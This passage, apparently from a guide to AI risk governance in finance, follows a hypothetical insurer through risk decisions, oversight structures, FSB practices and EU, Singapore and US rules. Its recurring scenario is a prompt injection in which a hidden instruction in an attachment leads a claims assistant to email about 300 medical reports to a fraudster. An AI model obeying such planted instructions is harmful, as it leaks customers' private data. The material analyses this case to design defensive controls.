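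## Who uses the scenarios, and what do regulators expect?

Managers use risk scenarios to decide whether to allow an AI system, which limits to set, which controls to pay for and how much risk to accept. The board uses the scenarios to check those decisions against its risk appetite. Regulators rarely require scenarios explicitly, but their rules increasingly require elements of a good one, such as a named owner and an assessment of how much harm a failure could do.

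### Seven decisions about one scenario

In Calder Mutual's injection scenario, a fraudster hides instructions in an attachment that make the claims assistant email him roughly 300 medical reports. Several people have to act on this scenario, and each needs only part of the analysis.

| Decision | Who decides | Information needed | Calder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, restrict or reject the use | Head of claims, after the risk function has challenged her estimate | What the assistant saves, and the likely loss with and without restrictions | Restrict |
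| Set a limit | The board for the firm, the head of claims for the system | The largest loss, and the most customers one failure could affect | One claim file and one address per reply |
| Fund a control | Finance director, because IT pays and claims benefits | The yearly cost, and the loss that existing controls don't already prevent | Pay for the limit but not for a second reader |
| Negotiate with the supplier | Lawyers and purchasing staff, on the head of claims' instructions | Which model answers, how it did in tests, and how soon the supplier reports faults | Notice of model changes, and of security incidents within 24 hours |
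| Buy insurance | Finance director, with a broker | Exclusions, and the part of each loss that Calder pays itself | Cover for the largest thefts only |
| Accept the remaining risk | Head of claims up to a set amount, the chief executive above it | Residual risk, test results and a date for review | Accept for one year |
| Report to the board | Head of risk | Losses, failed tests and overdue repairs | One page every quarter |

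Whether to restrict the assistant depends on how much it is worth. It sends 40,000 letters a year without review. Handlers would need about 6,700 hours to write them, which is a year's work for four people. Suppose those four people would cost $240,000 a year. In the earlier simulation, the average loss from thefts was $1.2 million a year. Suppose also that limiting the assistant to one file and one address costs $20,000 a year and prevents 95% of that loss.

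| Option | Staff cost saved | Cost of the limit | Average loss from thefts | Net yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve as it is | $240,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | −$960,000 |
| Restrict | $240,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | +$160,000 |
| Reject | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Restricting is still the best option at Calder's lower estimate of $0.6 million. But the table covers only one scenario, and false letters could easily use up the remaining $160,000.

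The order in which Calder considers its controls also matters. Having a second person read every letter would cost $800,000 a year. That may look worthwhile before the limit is in place, but afterwards the second reader could prevent at most $60,000 of theft. The head of claims could still argue for a second reader to catch false statements about cover, but she would need the figures from the false-statement scenario to make that case.

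A dollar limit can be misleading. Suppose the board accepts any system whose loss exceeds $1 million in no more than one year in 20. With the restriction, the chance of a theft in any year falls from about 40% to about 4%, so the assistant passes, even though a theft could still cost $4 million. The board therefore needs a second limit, for example that no single failure of an AI system may expose more than one customer's medical file. IT can build that rule into the software, which it can't do with a dollar limit.

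Calder is a small customer and may not get the supplier terms it wants. Even JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, raised this concern in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international regulatory body in July 2026. The bank noted that a firm's oversight of an agent it buys may depend on what the supplier reveals, and asked for policies that set minimum controls for suppliers. If Calder's supplier refuses to announce model changes, Calder can run its nightly tests and keep the assistant's permissions narrow, or buy from someone else.

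The finance director needs to check the wording of the insurance policy against the scenario. A policy that covers "unauthorised access" might not pay if Calder's own assistant sent the files. An opinion article in American Banker warns that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover for AI. It also cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This percentage is of little use to Calder because there was almost nothing to sue over in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

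Whoever accepts the remaining risk should sign for a fixed period, and the acceptance should lapse if someone widens the assistant's permissions. The board can do much more with a report that the limit failed its last test and the repair is six weeks late than with the news that 2% of test attacks succeeded.

### The three lines model

Financial firms usually divide these duties using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the business, which takes the risk and runs the controls, so at Calder it includes the head of claims and the IT staff who maintain the email tool. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which set standards and challenge the business's estimates. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee.

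For the prompt injection scenario, the head of claims estimates that 2% of hostile emails succeed. The head of risk asks where that number came from and sets the pass mark for the test. An internal auditor picks a few forbidden requests, sends them to the email tool herself and compares the results with what the other two reported. She shouldn't help design the limit, because she would then be auditing her own work.

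There is little empirical evidence that the model makes firms safer, and critics point out that a business may take less care if it expects someone else to catch its mistakes. AI also makes the lines harder to separate. *Risk Live*, Risk.net's conference coverage, reports that banks' model risk managers want to be involved while the business develops an AI system and expect the first line to lead testing. Early involvement would let them object to an account with too much access before anyone builds on it, but it may also make them less willing to criticise a design they helped to shape.

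### Who should oversee AI risk?

WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that banks disagree about who should oversee AI internally. Some treat it as a model risk, for the specialists who check the statistical models that banks use to price loans or forecast losses. Others treat it as an enterprise risk, which senior leadership should oversee.

Model risk teams already keep an inventory of models and test them independently of the people who built them. In *One inventory, one lifecycle*, Elena Marova of Moody's argues that banks should extend this system to AI, with extra checks on matters such as training data and bias. She warns that a separate framework could create blind spots, especially where one product combines ordinary statistics with machine learning. Moody's advises banks on this work, so it has an interest in what they decide. But the practical point is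 a good one, because if Calder kept two inventories, each team could assume the other had listed the coding agent.

The injection scenario supports the case for managing AI risk within enterprise risk management. Even if the assistant's model performed exactly as its tests predicted, the theft would still happen because the assistant's account can open every file and its email tool can send to any address. A model specialist can measure how often the model follows hidden instructions, but has no authority over email permissions or the supplier's contract. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) in Sydney designed its AI risk framework for Australian financial firms to fit within their existing enterprise risk management.

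Lloyds Banking Group has given its model risk office ultimate responsibility for the roll-out of AI systems, according to Risk.net's *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*. Suzanne Brink, the group's head of responsible AI, said this gives the bank "true accountability" in its second line. The arrangement is clear but unusual, because the second line normally challenges decisions that the business makes. That may leave internal audit as the only group that can judge the roll-out from outside.

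The business still has a role at Lloyds, where a use case goes live only when all its accountable owners are satisfied that they have dealt with the risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Practical Lessons From Lloyds' Agentic AI Security Playbook*. Lloyds also registers its agents in one internal marketplace. The approval rule lets several people stop a launch, but it doesn't establish who switches off an agent outside working hours. A firm that copies the arrangement should name that person separately.

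Risk.net surveyed 61 banks for its 2026 operational risk study and found that accountability for AI risk was fragmented and that most banks lacked enough controls to contain it. Its separate study of model risk also found fragmented ownership, although most banks in that study had set up AI governance committees, according to *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*. A committee can approve a system without making any of its members accountable for the result.

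The 61-bank study also found that 81% of banks use AI to help manage at least one operational risk. For information security, 28% have it in production and another 43% in pilots or limited use. The second line therefore often uses AI as well as overseeing it. If Calder's head of risk used a language model to rate suppliers, she would own the scenario in which it wrongly clears one, and someone outside her team would have to challenge her estimate.

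Risk.net's *Risk appetite* page reports that enterprise risk teams with the right to veto a launch are mostly at the largest lenders, which use it only as a last resort. Calder probably doesn't need to settle the dispute between the two camps. With two AI tools, it can keep one inventory, leave each scenario with the business manager who controls the tool's use, hire a model specialist for the tests and give the head of risk the right to suspend either tool.

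### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Like the FSB's other decisions, the practices are not legally binding. The law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors anyway, according to its note on the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

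Four of the 12 practices concern governance across the whole firm, and PYMNTS quotes the FSB as wanting the board and senior management to align AI with the firm's "business model, risk appetite and strategy". The other eight cover an AI system from first proposal to retirement. The FSB also counts the risk of not adopting AI, such as a weaker ability to detect cyber threats. Calder could consider this risk when deciding whether to reject a use, but it would need an estimate, not just the worry that competitors are moving faster.

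One of the eight is a "systematic assessment of the materiality and risks" of each use, at the start and afterwards. Materiality means how much a use matters to the firm and its customers, and it can differ greatly between two uses of the same model. If Calder's assistant suggested titles for internal meetings, a hostile attachment could do little more than embarrass someone. The assistant that answers claimants handles medical details and 60,000 emails a year, so it should have stricter tests and more senior approval. The firm has to repeat the assessment because a harmless use can become material after one change, such as access to the customer files.

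The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between the draft and the final version. In June it suggested human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a threshold, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that how closely humans oversee a system should depend on the materiality and risk of its use and on how autonomous, complex and explainable it is.

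JPMorgan Chase had proposed something similar, which it called escalation boundaries. It would set them by an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders, and it would ban some actions outright. Calder could apply this to its claims assistant as follows:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a fixed status message to the address on the claim | No approval | Minor, and a second message can correct it |
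| Write about cover or money | A handler approves | The claimant may spend money because of it |
| Change the address on a claim | A handler phones the claimant on the old number, and a colleague approves | Later replies would go to the new address |
| Open another customer's file while answering a claimant | Never allowed | A reply to one claimant never needs it |

Ordinary software has to apply these triggers, because a hostile attachment could cause the model to classify an action as needing no approval. JPMorgan Chase also warned that human review has practical limits when agents work in many steps or with one another, and recommended additional safeguards that check an action before it takes effect. It suggested reviewing how often approvers approve, change or override what they see, to detect those who agree to everything. Only one in five banks use tools to monitor how well such review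 works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*.

The best-known change in the final version is the removal of the phrase "synthetic employees". The draft had said that firms could treat agents this way by adapting their personnel controls. The comparison makes some sense, because an agent, like a new employee, needs its own login, limited access and a supervisor. JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls would resemble those for employees, but it asked the FSB to drop the label and focus on what firms need for attribution, accountability and oversight.

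In the final version, the FSB instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The FSB attributed its stronger advice on agents to feedback, growing interest among firms and the technology's distinct risks. It is unclear how much any one response influenced the advice.

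The deletion was right, because the comparison fails where a firm would most want to rely on it. A handler who receives an attachment with the instruction "email me 300 medical reports" will refuse, even without training for that case, and she knows she could lose her job. An agent doesn't face that deterrent, and it can repeat one mistake in thousands of letters in an afternoon. The FSB also notes that an agent's behaviour can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm that thinks of the agent as a colleague might give it the same access as a human colleague after a few months of good performance.

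The draft recommended that firms keep the ability to provide an AI-enabled service manually during a disruption. In another response, AI Standards Lab questioned whether staff would still have the skills. Calder's plan for a suspended assistant relies on handlers writing 160 extra letters a day, which they may not be able to do after three years of only approving drafts. Calder could have each handler write a few letters a week unaided to stay in practice. AI Standards Lab also pointed out that using several suppliers may not help if their models fail in the same way, a risk that no single firm can detect by checking its own systems.

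### What binds, and what is voluntary

An organisation's duties depend on where it operates, what it uses AI for and whether it is a financial firm. Suppose Calder sells its policies in the EU and has a branch in Singapore.

| Rule | Status | Main effect on Calder's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | People must know they are dealing with AI. The high-risk duties probably don't apply |
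| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Binding | Calder must report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding on most EU financial firms | The board answers for technology risk, and Calder must report major incidents |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Not legally binding, but supervisors consider them | An inventory, materiality assessments and controls |
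| US guidance on model risk | Voluntary, for banks | None, because it excludes generative AI and Calder is not a bank |
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | A useful comparison for Calder's own rules |

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It has banned a few, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Its strictest duties for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A firm that uses such a system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

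Calder sells home and motor cover, so its claims assistant probably falls outside the Act's high-risk list, although a product that priced health insurance would be on it. An injection attack can therefore expose 300 medical reports without involving the high-risk rules. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since August 2026. The Act also influences firms beyond its legal reach. The 61-bank study found that it was the main driver of banks' new AI risk frameworks, including those of banks outside Europe.

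The GDPR applies more directly to the theft. An organisation must notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It can send missing details later. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A theft of medical reports would almost certainly be high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring organisations to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches. Calder should plan for 72 hours until such a change takes effect.

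DORA, which has applied since January 2025, sets a shorter deadline. Financial firms must classify technology incidents using criteria such as the number of clients affected and the data lost. They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it, then send fuller reports later. So if the theft counts as major, Calder's first report is due by Tuesday morning, two days before the GDPR deadline. DORA also makes the board ultimately responsible for technology risk. It prescribes terms for contracts with technology suppliers, which strengthens Calder's position in its negotiation. DORA covers an assistant that runs on a supplier's model, even though it has no chapter on AI.

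The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) put its AI risk guidelines out for consultation in November 2025, and proposed a 12-month transition period after the final version. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their size and use of AI. A firm would list its AI systems and rate the materiality of each by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Calder's assistant would score high on impact because of the medical details, and on reliance because it sends two-thirds of the letters without anyone reading them first. Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS may consider how well a firm follows it when judging the firm's risk. A companion handbook from Project MindForge, a collaboration between MAS and banks, insurers and technology companies, collects practices that firms can use to apply the guidelines.

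Three American bank supervisors, including the OCC, moved in the other direction on 17 April 2026, when they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

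KPMG explains that American supervisors will still criticise a bank's poor risk management if it is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A bank whose AI assistant emailed out medical or financial records would be held responsible whatever the model risk guidance covered. Because of the exclusion, banks have to decide for themselves what good practice is, perhaps using the Treasury's voluntary framework for financial firms. The agencies also plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, but had not yet done so when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

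The exclusion also weakens the case for leaving AI with model risk teams, at least in the United States. ProSight, a financial industry association, says the exclusion fits a trend towards recording AI in separate inventories. American insurers answer to state regulators instead, many of which have adopted a model bulletin stating that they expect insurers to have a written programme for managing AI.

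### Scenarios in capital planning

Banks must hold capital against operational losses, and they also use scenarios to help decide how much. Under Pillar 1 of the Basel rules, a formula sets the minimum. Under Pillar 2, the bank assesses its own needs, and its supervisor reviews the assessment and can demand more capital. If the formula gives $80 million but the bank's severe scenarios together suggest $100 million, the bank might hold the extra $20 million.

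Combining the scenarios is the difficult part. Suppose a bank has two, each with a 1% chance of costing $50 million in a year. If they are independent, both happen in only one year out of 10,000. If both result from the failure of the same AI supplier, the bank loses $100 million in one year out of 100. The estimate of the combined loss therefore depends heavily on a judgement about shared causes, for which there may be no data.

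Risk.net reports that half of the banks in its 2026 study use scenarios to set Pillar 2 capital for third-party risk, which would include the failure of a model supplier. Banks insure against cyber risk but rarely claim. Some large banks want supervisors to reduce their Pillar 2 requirement in return for holding insurance, but supervisors have reason to be cautious because a policy may pay out late.

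Few sectors outside banking have an equivalent. A hospital or retailer may write the same four scenarios, but no regulator uses them to set an amount of money that the organization must hold in reserve. The organization uses them for budgets, insurance and emergency plans, and perhaps nobody outside will challenge its numbers. Banks are treated differently because their failure can harm depositors and spread to other banks. Insurers come closest to banks. In the EU, a formula sets most insurers' capital for operational risk, and each insurer must also assess its own risks and solvency. The rules aim for insurers to have enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. Under Calder's assumptions, thefts involving the restricted assistant would cause losses of nearly $3 million in a year that bad.

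Capital keeps a firm solvent after a loss, but it doesn't prevent the loss or recover a leaked medical report. Calder's customers would be much better off if it spent $20,000 on the limit than if it held $3 million against the injection scenario.

### Paperwork that protects the firm

Critics of documented risk management argue that it protects firms more than their customers. A firm writes a scenario, records that someone accepted it, and produces the file if a regulator asks. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the FSB, describes a gap between what organisations attest to about their AI governance and what EthicAI observes when it assesses them. EthicAI sells these assessments, so it benefits if others believe in the gap, but Calder's old register entry was an example of one. An auditor accepted "Rating: high. Owner: IT" for years while the assistant's account could open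 every record.

The objection is about more than neglect, because the estimates count only the firm's losses. Calder's $1 million estimate for a theft includes $1,500 in compensation for each claimant, but a woman whose employer learns of her psychiatric history may lose far more than that. The estimates also treat a theft that nobody discovers as costing Calder nothing, so better detection raises the scenario's estimated cost. A manager who judged controls only by Calder's own losses might therefore decide against trying to detect thefts.

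Two individual responses to the FSB suggest how to make the records harder to fake. Devin wanted firms to be able to show that relying on an AI output was justified at the time. Stephen T wanted each aspiration turned into a control that an examiner can check, such as tested deactivation. Calder's file on the injection scenario should therefore include a test that an examiner could repeat in five minutes, showing that the email tool blocked an outside address.

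A written scenario can also count against the firm. If Calder records that one account gives access to all 400,000 files, accepts the risk for another year and then suffers the theft, the claimants' lawyers can show that Calder knew about the weakness. This gives the head of claims a reason to fix the account, but it also gives Calder's lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer wording. Supervisors can discourage vague wording by treating a firm that records the weakness candidly and funds a repair more leniently than one whose register lists only "data leakage".

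None of this requires the firm to count harm to its customers. Calder can do so by recording how many people a failure could affect and how it could harm them, alongside the cost in dollars, and by setting a limit for each. It should also report how it found each incident, because a year is bad if claimants find every mistake before Calder does, even if few of them ask for money.
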